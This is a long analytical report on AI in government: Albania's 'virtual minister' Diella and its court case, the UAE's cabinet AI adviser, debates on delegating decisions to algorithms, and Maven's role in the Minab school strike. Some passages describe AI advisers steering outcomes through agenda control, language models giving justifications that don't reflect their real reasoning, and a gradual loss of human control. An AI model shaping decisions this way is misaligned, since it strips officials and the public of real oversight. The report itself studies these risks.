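Diella's face and voice belong to the Albanian actor Anila Bisha. In February 2026 she sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama in the administrative court in Tirana. According to NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për 'Diellën'* (2026), her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania and expired on 31 December 2025. She asked the court to stop the government from using her image until the case was decided. The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless but said it welcomed a ruling. The case was still pending in May.

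In an earlier television interview, which NOA reprints, Bisha said she had spoken for half an hour without a break so the developers could capture her mouth movements, and had recorded about five hours of text. When asked whether Diella could give answers she had never recorded, Bisha said she didn't know and that she was only the face and the voice.

If Bisha wins, the government may have to find a new avatar, but the procurement plans could continue unchanged. The lawsuit still illustrates a wider problem. Bisha agreed to lend her face to a program that helps people get certificates, and the government then used the same face for a political office. A citizen may trust the assistant because it found her a birth certificate, but that doesn't show whether AKSHI can evaluate a €10 million tender fairly.

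### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama responsibilities that had no basis in the constitution or the law, and had ignored the rules for appointing ministers. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority, deciding that it couldn't hear the case, and on 9 November it published its reasons. The decrees remain in force, but as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out, the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

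The court's announcement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), considers three powers that Article 131 of the constitution gives the court:

- *Reviewing general rules.* The court can strike down acts that lay down rules. It found that the passages about Diella affected only one person, Rama, and did not by themselves create any new power or structure.
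- *Settling disputes between state bodies.* The judges said that a dispute over powers can exist even if the bodies involved deny it. But the deputies were not a party to any such dispute, and it had not directly harmed them, so they lacked standing.
- *Checking whether officials are eligible.* This covers ministers. Whatever words the decrees used, the court found no actual office-holder whose appointment it could examine.

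In passages from its full reasons quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court describes Diella, the virtual minister, as an AI program and a tool for processing data in tenders. The court reasons that the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to Diella because it is not a natural person, has no legal capacity or rights of its own, and cannot act independently. It also finds that Diella isn't a ministry, because it lacks a ministry's staff structure, property and legal responsibility.

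The opposition's best argument was that a program can't be a minister. The court agreed that Diella wasn't one, so it had no minister whose eligibility it could review. If Rama had chosen an ineligible human, the judges could have examined the appointment. A dispute over powers would presumably need a challenger whose own powers were at stake, such as parliament as a whole, where Rama's party has a majority.

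Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they thought the court should have examined the merits, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, calling Diella a minister was more than a political choice or a matter of image, because the title conflicts with the laws on how the cabinet and the administration work. The majority can answer that a title with no legal effect transfers no power. But the public uses titles to work out who is in charge, and someone who believes that Diella decides tenders may not think to blame Rama.

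Another judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the fact that the decrees set no general rule was enough to decide the case, and objected that the majority had also ruled on two kinds of claim the deputies never made. He warned that the court might later treat those questions as settled and turn away someone who does raise them.

Although it declined to judge the appointment, the court set out principles for any public body that uses AI. Technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to state bodies and officials. Radio Nacional lists the safeguards the court named:

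- a clear and predictable legal framework, especially where the output may affect people's rights, duties or legal interests
- oversight by people and institutions
- cybersecurity
- protection of personal data
- protection against discrimination and algorithmic bias
- the possibility of suspending the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data
- continued responsibility of the body or official to whom the law gave the power, who may not use the technology as an excuse

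The power to suspend Diella is the most practical of these, and goes beyond the monitoring and audit powers that Australia's Royal Commission recommended. It would be stronger if someone outside the government could use it. The decrees make Rama responsible for running Diella, so he would be the one to suspend a system he has promoted around the world.

The court didn't test Diella against its own list. Albania had little law on AI when Rama made the announcement. In December 2025 two civil society organisations, AHC and SCIDEV (2025), found that the existing rules gave technical guidance but set no clear duties and no mechanism for oversight, and that the government's AI methodology was only advisory. The government has since put a draft AI law modelled on the EU's AI Act out for public consultation (Albanian Council of Ministers, *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale*).

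The Albanian ruling also concerns only who legally holds the power to decide, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly a bank relied on a score. By the Albanian judges' reasoning, an official who signs all of Diella's evaluations without reading them would still be the one deciding. This makes it easy to identify who is responsible but doesn't ensure that the official reads the bids.

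### A wrongly rejected bid

Suppose the new system is running and a builder submits the lowest bid to build a school. The software rejects it because a registry still shows a tax debt that he paid in March. The tax office kept the faulty record, AKSHI or the new company maintains the software, the Central Purchasing Operator runs the tender, and Rama is responsible for Diella as a whole. Each of them could plausibly refer the builder to another.

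Under the court's principle, whoever has the legal power to award the contract must answer for the builder's rejection, and that is probably the Operator. This works well if the Operator's staff can see which registry entry caused the rejection and have the power to correct the result. If they can only forward his complaint to the programmers, the law holds them responsible for something they don't control. Rama promised that every step would be traceable, which would help a great deal if the builder can see the record too.

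A similar problem could arise in parliament. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 digital "children" of Diella, one AI assistant for each Socialist deputy. According to Mondaq, they would transcribe sessions, brief deputies on debates they had missed and suggest responses, and the government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. The assistants would only advise, but if an agency under the prime minister writes their instructions, that agency will influence what deputies read about the government they are supposed to hold to account.

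### An adviser in the Emirates' cabinet

In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would have the same role on the Ministerial Development Council, which considers proposals before they reach the cabinet, and on the boards of all federal agencies and government companies. It was meant to support these bodies' decisions, analyse them as they were made, and give technical advice.

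The announcement gave the system no vote, and the constitution leaves little room for one. It defines the cabinet as the prime minister, his deputy and ministers chosen from among citizens, and it requires a majority of members for cabinet decisions. In this report's terms, the system's role is advisory.

Its practical influence is much harder to judge. The constitution makes the cabinet's deliberations secret, so outsiders can't see what the system has advised since its start date in January 2026, or whether any minister changed their mind because of it. The cabinet could measure that influence with a trial like Wisconsin's, by withholding the system's analysis from randomly chosen agenda items and comparing how often ministers amended or rejected proposals with and without it.

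Using one system at every level also makes its errors harder to catch, because each body relies on the same forecast. Suppose a state water company wants to build a desalination plant, and the AI system overestimates future demand by 30%. The company's board approves the plant based on that forecast. The Ministerial Development Council and then the cabinet ask the same system to check the figures, get the same answer, and approve the plant too.

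The announcement did not identify a supplier or the people who would choose the data and write the instructions. Those choices are partly political when the system advises a cabinet. A system instructed to rank proposals by economic growth may place a new port above a hospital, while ranking them by lives saved may reverse the order. A minister who sees only the ranking could mistake either result for a technical finding.

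The Emirati constitution makes the prime minister and ministers jointly responsible for government policy to the country's president and the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. A minister who follows bad advice therefore remains responsible, as in Albania. But in the Emirates the people entitled to an explanation are the rulers who chose the government, whereas in Albania the opposition could go to court. It lost its case but obtained a public judgment, a list of safeguards and two published dissents.

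In 2026 Sheikh Mohammed went further, announcing that the government aimed to run half of its sectors, services and operations with AI agents within two years. An agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. Many of these tasks will be harmless, such as renewing a driving licence for someone who meets every condition. An agent that refuses to renew a licence has an executive role, whatever the title of the cabinet's own AI system, and the driver will need to know which official can reverse the refusal.

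## Should an AI ever hold the decision itself?

Albania's Constitutional Court ruled that technology cannot take over powers that the law gives to officials, while the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to run half of its government's operations. The Albanian judges were applying their own constitution, so their ruling doesn't settle whether a country should change its laws to let software decide. Supporters of such a change point out that officials often decide badly. Many opponents accept that, but think accuracy alone doesn't make a public decision legitimate.

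### Noise and bias

Suppose two officials read the same claim for disability benefit, and one grants it while the other refuses. Neither is prejudiced, but the claimant's income depends on which official gets her file. *Noise* is unwanted variation like this between decisions that should be the same, whereas bias pushes decisions in one direction.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sees noise, or unwanted variation in judgments, as a strong reason to use algorithms in government. *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) argues that algorithms eliminate noise, and so prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. Because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts, they can also counteract cognitive biases.

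Sunstein's main evidence is the simulation of New York bail decisions by Kleinberg and co-authors. *The use of algorithms in society* (2023), an essay on the Blog of the APA, adds that the strictest judges didn't reserve their strictness for the riskiest defendants. With the algorithm's choices, they could have jailed as many people and reduced crime by 75.8% more, or kept the same reduction while jailing only 48.2% as many. Sunstein blames what he calls Current Offense Bias, judges' habit of giving too much weight to the current charge.

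But removing noise doesn't remove bias, and a program can make smaller errors than officials and still leave claimants worse off on average. Suppose a claimant should get €1,000 a month. Three equally busy officials would award her €800, €1,000 and €1,200, so they are wrong by €133 on average. A program that always awards €900 is wrong by only €100. But it underpays 10,000 such claimants by €1 million a month in total, while the officials' overpayments and underpayments roughly cancel out.

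A consistent error is easier to correct if someone notices it and wants to correct it, because one change to the program fixes it for everyone. Robodebt's averaging was consistent, and the department used it for more than four years.

Sunstein's claim also fits some kinds of software better than others. A points-based score always gives the same result for the same file, but a large language model may not, and rewording a claimant's letter can change its answer. An agency that wants to remove noise would have to test for it by submitting the same case many times.

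Sunstein grants that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs come from discriminatory decisions, or if discrimination affects the outcome it predicts. He proposes comparing the costs and benefits of each use. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he considers algorithms most useful where officials are likely to make errors and algorithms are not.

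### What American law might allow

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr ask whether US agencies could legally let machine-learning systems make decisions. They consider both "adjudicating by algorithm", such as ruling on a benefit claim or a licence, and "regulating by robot", in which an algorithm chooses among possible rules and the agency gives its choice legal force. They conclude that both can fit comfortably within existing legal doctrine if agencies use them properly.

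The nondelegation doctrine may be an obstacle, because it requires Congress to give an "intelligible principle" to guide any power it delegates. A learning algorithm may meet this test more easily than an official with a vague mandate, since its designers have to give it a definite goal, such as minimising wrong payments. Due process may be another obstacle. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. An accurate program has a low risk of error, but a claimant could reply that a phone call from an official would catch many of the remaining errors with little burden on the government.

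Coglianese and Lehr don't think legality settles the matter, and they expect some uses to need further safeguards. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) add that an agency shouldn't judge a digital system by whether it is perfect, because officials also follow procedures ("human algorithms") that can work badly. The agency should instead check that the task suits machine learning and that the system would demonstrably improve on what it does now.

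Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies hold their large delegated powers because people trust their expertise. If a benefits agency buys a model that its own staff can't explain, it is hard to see why Congress should delegate the decision to that agency rather than to anyone else who could afford the model. This objection is weaker when the agency's own experts built the model and can test it.

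### Rule by systems people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithms *algocracy*. In *The threat of algocracy* (2016), he models his argument on an objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. The objection is that people have a claim to take part in the decisions that govern them, or at least to understand and contest the reasons. The systems that perform best may be the hardest to understand, so a government that keeps choosing them could lose its legitimacy even as its decisions improve.

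Danaher considers two responses, resistance, which means keeping such systems out, and accommodation, which means finding ways for people to keep taking part alongside them. He doubts either will work without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions. Resistance, for instance, could mean knowingly keeping a less accurate process.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to them. This seems right for many ordinary decisions, and it implies that a good appeal process can make up for some opacity. If software refuses a parking permit for reasons nobody can follow, but an official will decide the application afresh on request, the applicant has lost little. Without that option, she can't challenge the refusal because she doesn't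 know the reason for it.

Danaher's opponents can also argue that people often accept authority they don't understand. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. They don't need to understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its track record. A patient may trust a surgeon in this way. But somebody must be able to check the record independently. This is fairly easy for a program that calculates pensions and much harder for a bail score, because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released.

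Rost also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone the right to rule. A dietitian may know what I should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to take away my food. Rost applies these ideas mainly to a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. He thinks it would fail four of his six tests for legitimate government, and that better institutions might fix only two of those failures.

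The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that those who exercise power through computational systems owe an explanation to the whole political community, as well as to the people affected. The community needs this explanation to judge whether they are using their power legitimately. A government would therefore have to explain why it chose this aim for the system and who had the right to choose it, as well as telling a claimant which figure caused her refusal.

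In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), Coglianese and Lehr set a lower standard, arguing that agencies can meet legal and public demands by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Such a general account could satisfy part of Lazar's duty, since the purpose is often the most political choice, but it would not tell a particular claimant what went wrong in her case. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* argues that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Even a full explanation changes nothing unless someone can act on it.

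### Deciding each case on its merits

Reuben Binns, an Oxford researcher, has defended human decision-making on the ground of individual justice, the idea that an official should judge each case on its merits without generalising from other people. Suppose a claimant has missed three appointments because she was nursing her dying mother, but most people who miss that many have found work. A system trained on past cases may treat her as if she had found work too.

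When the main tools were scores built from a few fields, one could argue that the machine didn't have the information. Current language models can read the claimant's letter and take account of her mother, so that version of the argument has weakened. But somebody must still decide how much a new kind of excuse should count, and that may mean going against the pattern of every earlier decision.

This is also where Binns and Sunstein conflict most directly. Two officials might both consider the claimant's situation carefully and still disagree about whether it excuses a third missed appointment. Sunstein regards that disagreement as noise, while a defender of individual judgment may accept it as a consequence of taking her case seriously. An agency can reduce the inconsistency by having a panel discuss unusual cases and publish its reasons, so that later claimants in the same position get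 the same answer.

### The Non-Delegable Core

Engin and colleagues base the "non-delegable core" mentioned earlier on accountability. In their July 2026 paper, they say a government cannot legitimately delegate a decision to an algorithm if it does any of the following:

- determines fundamental rights
- exercises coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgment in context that nobody can fully specify in advance

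In decisions such as bail, welfare and child protection, a human must take part in the decision itself. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the results later is not enough.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Better computers might one day overcome this objection. Engin and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on how good an algorithm's judgment can be. They argue that an accountable decision-maker must bear responsibility and be open to sanction, removal or overruling. An agency can make a program's output answerable by logging it and inspecting the program's logic, but the program still can't bear responsibility for that output.

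Engin and colleagues reply to several attempts to get round this. One is to argue that a program's decisions really belong to the people who wrote its rules. They answer that the core consists of decisions for which no rule written in advance is adequate. Another is to have a second AI check the first, but this only adds a link to a chain that still doesn't end with a person.

They also recognise that some harms appear only across many decisions. Deleting one post rarely threatens democracy, but millions of decisions about what to delete or promote can narrow what citizens are able to discuss. Here they ask for continuous monitoring by an institution that can correct the pattern, since a person overseeing each decision wouldn't see it.

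### A machine that errs less than any official

Engin and colleagues concede that a well-designed system may be more consistent and easier to contest than a human bureaucracy. They say this improves what the system does but doesn't change who is accountable for it. How much that matters depends on what is lost when a human decides.

Suppose the best official in the country gets 5% of disability claims wrong and a machine gets 1% wrong. Out of 10,000 claims, the official makes 500 errors and the machine makes 100. If an official must make each decision with the machine's advice, she could approve everything it recommends. That would keep the errors at 100, but Engin and colleagues would say she has in effect delegated the decisions. If she instead departs from the advice in 300 cases, she might correct 30 of the machine's errors and replace 270 correct recommendations with wrong decisions.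 There would then be 340 errors, so 240 more people would get the wrong decision.

A claimant among those 240 might well prefer a correct decision to an official she can hold responsible for an incorrect one. Engin and colleagues partly recognize this, since another of their principles is that a state fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve results. They think a state can usually reconcile the two demands, but not within the core.

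Their argument shows that someone must answer for the 100 errors, but it is less convincing about why that person must decide each claim. In their own account of traditional government, a minister is responsible for thousands of decisions by officials she has never met. A minister could similarly answer for a machine, with the power to suspend it and a duty to compensate the people it harms. They can reply that her officials are themselves responsible agents, so a human still decides each case, and that a minister who can't understand the machine has responsibility without control.

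The four criteria also cover very different decisions. Camera software that automatically fines speeding drivers exercises coercive power, but the offence is easy to specify and the state can refund a mistaken fine. Read literally, the core would require a human to decide every fine, which seems hard to justify. Removing a child from her parents meets all four criteria, and an apology years later does little to make up for a mistaken removal. The case for a human decision is much stronger there, but a more accurate machine would also prevent the worst errors in those cases. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work.

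A reasonable compromise for disability claims is that the machine could grant claims by itself but send every proposed refusal to an official. If it would grant 7,000 of the 10,000, she would have more time for the other 3,000, and no one would lose an income without a human decision. She would also need to review a sample of the granted claims, because otherwise she would see only files the machine had flagged, as the Dutch officials did.

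### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures already delegate decisions to bodies that know more than they do, even though those bodies may drift from their purpose. Caputo (2025) draws on this experience in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* to suggest when AI systems might make decisions about governing AI. He presents his framework as preliminary.

Under his approach, people would first give the AI a limited task and a clear principle to guide it. They would have to delegate any question of major importance explicitly, and they might keep some areas entirely to themselves. He suggests that humans, or AIs under substantial human instruction, should design rules on critical risk thresholds and autonomous military AI. He applies the approach to three tasks.

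| Task | What the AI could do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the point at which a developer must fully evaluate a system's risks | Research and propose a threshold | Clear guidance and a set process, perhaps with final acceptance by an accountable human |
| Assigning red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses | Allocate them across risks | Explanations, and human sign-off on very large shifts |
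| Sharing computing power among users | Route requests, as some chatbots already do | Possibly procedural rules and rights to computing power that users can enforce |

Review would follow the American "hard look" doctrine, under which a court that can't tell whether an agency chose the right limit for a pollutant can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its real reasons. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons as well, and to consider and address public comments.

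It is hard to find out the real reasons for a current AI system's decision. A language model can produce a fluent justification that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer, and courts reject this kind of after-the-fact rationalisation from agencies. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and monitoring of its written reasoning will eventually reveal more than courts can learn about human officials. Until then, a reviewer could rerun the case with one fact changed and check whether the result changes as the stated reason implies.

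Engin and colleagues would object to another part of the comparison. Procedures constrain agencies partly because people run the agencies, and a president or legislature can dismiss those people or cut their budget. Neither threat has an obvious equivalent for an AI program. Caputo's framework therefore works best where a named person sets the principle and approves large changes, and he includes both requirements.

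A tax office could borrow much of this. Software might use a published aim to choose which returns to audit, record its reasons, and need approval before doubling the audits in any district. The software should not decide how far its own authority extends. Caputo points out that in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them power, because it thought deference left them too much autonomy.

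### Does biased use of advice justify an executive role?

Some judges have overridden risk scores unequally by race. Letting the score decide alone would remove that source of bias, but bias could still come from the data, the objective and the people who choose them, so unequal overrides alone don't justify giving the decision to the score.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, apply for a benefit, and 80 in each group are ineligible. The agency used to investigate group B more, so its software marks too many people in B as ineligible. The official who reviews the software's marks is more generous to group A.

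| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked ineligible by the software | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Overturned by the official | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Refused when the official decides | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Refused when the software decides | 100 | 150 | 250 |

If the software decides, the gap between the groups falls from 60 refusals to 50, so the official was adding to the discrimination. But the remaining gap of 50 comes entirely from the data, and 70 more people lose the benefit. Since only 160 applicants are ineligible, the software must wrongly refuse at least 90 people. With the official, the minimum is 40. The comparison could favour the software if most of her overrides were mistakes, so an agency needs to check them.

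The agency could also address her bias by hiding names and nationalities from her and comparing her override rates for the two groups. An executive system should have to outperform an official working under those conditions, because outperforming an unsupervised one proves little. Removing all overrides would also discard the good ones, like those of the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

The objective can matter more than the data or the official. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe a programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, that pays vendors to use AI to quickly reject requests for treatments it considers wasteful. They note that the government could equally have used AI to approve necessary treatment faster. A perfectly accurate system with no human prejudice could carry out either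 policy, with very different results for patients.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues, using a formal model, that whether to delegate depends on how accurate the AI is, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and what actions it can take. Suppose a tax office's system detects hidden income better than any official but gives no weight to hardship. If it can only send letters, the office may gain from letting it act alone, because an unnecessary letter does little harm. But if it can freeze accounts, it could force struggling shops to close.

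An agency that doesn't know how well an AI system's aims match its own can limit the system's discretion. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies limits on how many people an AI may treat and on what information it may use. A tax office, for example, might let software freeze at most ten accounts a week, which would limit the damage that even a badly mistaken or misused system could do before somebody checked it.

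### Settling the outcome by choosing the options

A person who makes the final decision may still not control the result. *Agenda control* is the power to influence an outcome by choosing which options people consider, or in what order. An adviser can have this power without any formal authority.

Suppose a coastal town floods regularly, and the government can build a wall, restore a marsh that would absorb the water, or relocate the residents. The environment minister would prefer the marsh, then the wall, then relocation. Her AI adviser screens out the marsh because its cost model leaves out the marsh's value to fisheries, and it recommends relocation over the wall. She chooses the wall instead. This counts as an override, but she never considered the option she would have liked best. Even if this happened every week, her override rate would suggest adequate human oversight.

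The adviser's power over her has limits. If it must offer at least two options, it can keep her from the marsh but can't make her choose relocation. Over a committee it can have much more power. Suppose three ministers vote by majority:

- Environment prefers the marsh, then the wall, then relocation.
- Finance prefers the wall, then relocation, then the marsh.
- Housing prefers relocation, then the marsh, then the wall.

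The marsh beats the wall by two votes to one, the wall beats relocation, and relocation beats the marsh. No option beats both of the others, so the order of voting determines which one wins.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall or relocation | Wall | Wall or marsh | Marsh |
| Marsh or relocation | Relocation | Relocation or wall | Wall |
| Marsh or wall | Marsh | Marsh or relocation | Relocation |

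Software that schedules the votes can produce any of the three results without hiding an option or stating anything false. Ministers who anticipate this could vote tactically in the first round, which would change the winner under each order from the one shown in the table. But each of the three results would still win under some order, so software that accounts for tactical voting could still produce any of them.

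*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published in April by the research organisation RAND, treats agenda control as one of three ways people can lose collective control. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

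The other two pathways change who decides: fewer people take part in *human disenfranchisement*, while AI systems join the deciding group in *AI enfranchisement*. On a benefits panel of five people that decides by majority, any three form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems replace two of the five people, only one of the ten coalitions is still all human. Six contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and both AIs. The people still have a majority, but they must now be unanimous to win without an AI's vote. If a third AI replaces another person, the AIs can decide without any human's vote.

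Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In their model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This can be harmless, as with a jury that must be unanimous, where the only decisive coalition is the whole jury. The coalition's size and membership show whether people have lost control.

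Agenda control is harder to detect with such counts. In the flood example, the three ministers keep their votes, and any two of them can still decide every vote they take. Their loss of influence becomes visible only when one examines which choices reached them and who arranged those choices. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want evaluations to measure whether AI affects the alternatives that people see, as well as who takes part.

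In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have and how many tasks a system handles. He stresses the trend because each handover may be sensible, yet thousands of them could produce a government in which no human really decides. That could be hard to reverse, since staff would have lost the skills and removing the systems would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For example, a benefits office might switch off its software for a week each year to see whether staff can still process claims.

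Boudreaux also writes down his own ideas before consulting a model, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The environment minister could ask her staff to do the same, and ask the adviser to list every option it rejected and why. The marsh would probably appear on both lists. Her staff would still need to know enough about fisheries to see why it was a mistake for the cost model to exclude it.

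## Maven and the war with Iran: AI target selection under human command

An adviser who chooses the options can settle much of a decision without having the power to make it. In the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, to compile lists of targets and propose ways of striking them, and officers approved the strikes. On the first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

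### From raw data to a proposed strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to use software to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Palantir has since turned it into a much broader system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the current version, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven gained Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, in late 2024. Anthropic has since lost its military work in a dispute with the Pentagon.

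| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, communications and other data into one picture | Analysts keep the records on each site |
| Predict | Detects, classifies and tracks objects | Analysts and imagery specialists judge what a site is |
| Frame options | Lists targets by type, ranks them, and proposes a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | Targeting staff and lawyers check the proposals |
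| Choose | Shows the options on a screen | A commander approves or rejects the strike |
| Carry out | Lets commanders act on a target from the same screen | Crews launch the weapon |
| Review | Goes through damage reports and produces a new list | Analysts assess the damage |

Stanley said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems and can now identify a target and choose how to strike it by clicking on a screen. At *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel in the fourth month of the war, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared the result to business software repackaged for the military.

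Jack Shanahan, a former Air Force officer and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also spoke there. He thought it fair to ask how much of Maven is AI and how much is ordinary matching of records from different sources. The distinction matters for Minab because a system can match records perfectly and still pass on an incorrect one.

### Who may order a strike

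Maven has an advisory role, in the terms used for tax offices and courts, because nothing happens until an officer acts. Shanahan said that a three-star commander usually decides whether to hit the proposed targets, while very sensitive ones may need a decision from a four-star commander, the defence secretary or even the White House. The main restrictions in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons apply to weapons that select targets by themselves, which Maven doesn't do.

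The time the officer has depends on the kind of target. Staff nominate and vet a *deliberate* target, such as a naval base, in advance. A *dynamic* target, such as a missile launcher leaving a bunker, appears during the fighting, and the whole process may take less than ten minutes. Minab was almost certainly a deliberate target, so the military had years to check it.

Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. According to the panel's moderator, he has confirmed that the command uses AI but noted that humans make the final decisions to strike. In a video briefing on 11 March, he said AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The two statements are compatible, but we can't tell from them how much an officer looks at before deciding.

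### A thousand targets in a day

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Cooper described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

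Feldstein calculated that 1,000 strikes a day leave about 70 seconds for each decision. The figure is closer to 86 seconds, but that is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent reviewing a target. Staff can review deliberate targets beforehand, and many people can work at once. For example, if 50 teams had split the 1,000 targets over two 12-hour days before the war, each team would have had 20 targets and more than an hour for each.

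The commander who gives final approval can't divide his work this way. Two minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take him more than 33 hours, so he has to rely on his staff's assurance that someone has checked them. Shanahan expected the commander's conversations with his staff to be very brief except for the most sensitive sites. The commander's approval therefore adds little protection unless his staff had time to check the targets properly.

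Maven could in principle have given them that time. Officials told Bloomberg that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). An army could use the saved hours to check the targets or to find more. Shanahan used to hope that automation would give analysts more time for review, but he is no longer sure, because the pressure to produce more targets has become so intense.

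### How the school stayed on the list

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 the school had a fence around it and a separate entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

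The American record still described the site as a military facility. A US government analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, years before the strike, but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who compiled the list therefore had no easy way to find out about the changes.

Accounts differ on how old the targeting intelligence was. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. The greater age fits the satellite evidence better, because the fence and the pitch were there by 2018. Alternatively, someone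 may have looked at a newer image and seen only a familiar group of roofs.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening strike, and analysts could not update every record in time. CNN's sources said the analysts started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a launcher has moved, but it relies on fixed buildings still being used for the same purpose.

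The Guard Corps' naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for this work, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry said planners had also decided not to bring in the team. These reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. They map the civilians around a target, so it is hard to see how one at Minab could have missed a school. The officials left open whether a review would have raised the alarm.

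Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. Klare gives a total of more than 170.

By early March an internal review had found that the United States was probably responsible, but the US government has not publicly accepted this. In July President Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

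### The part that AI played

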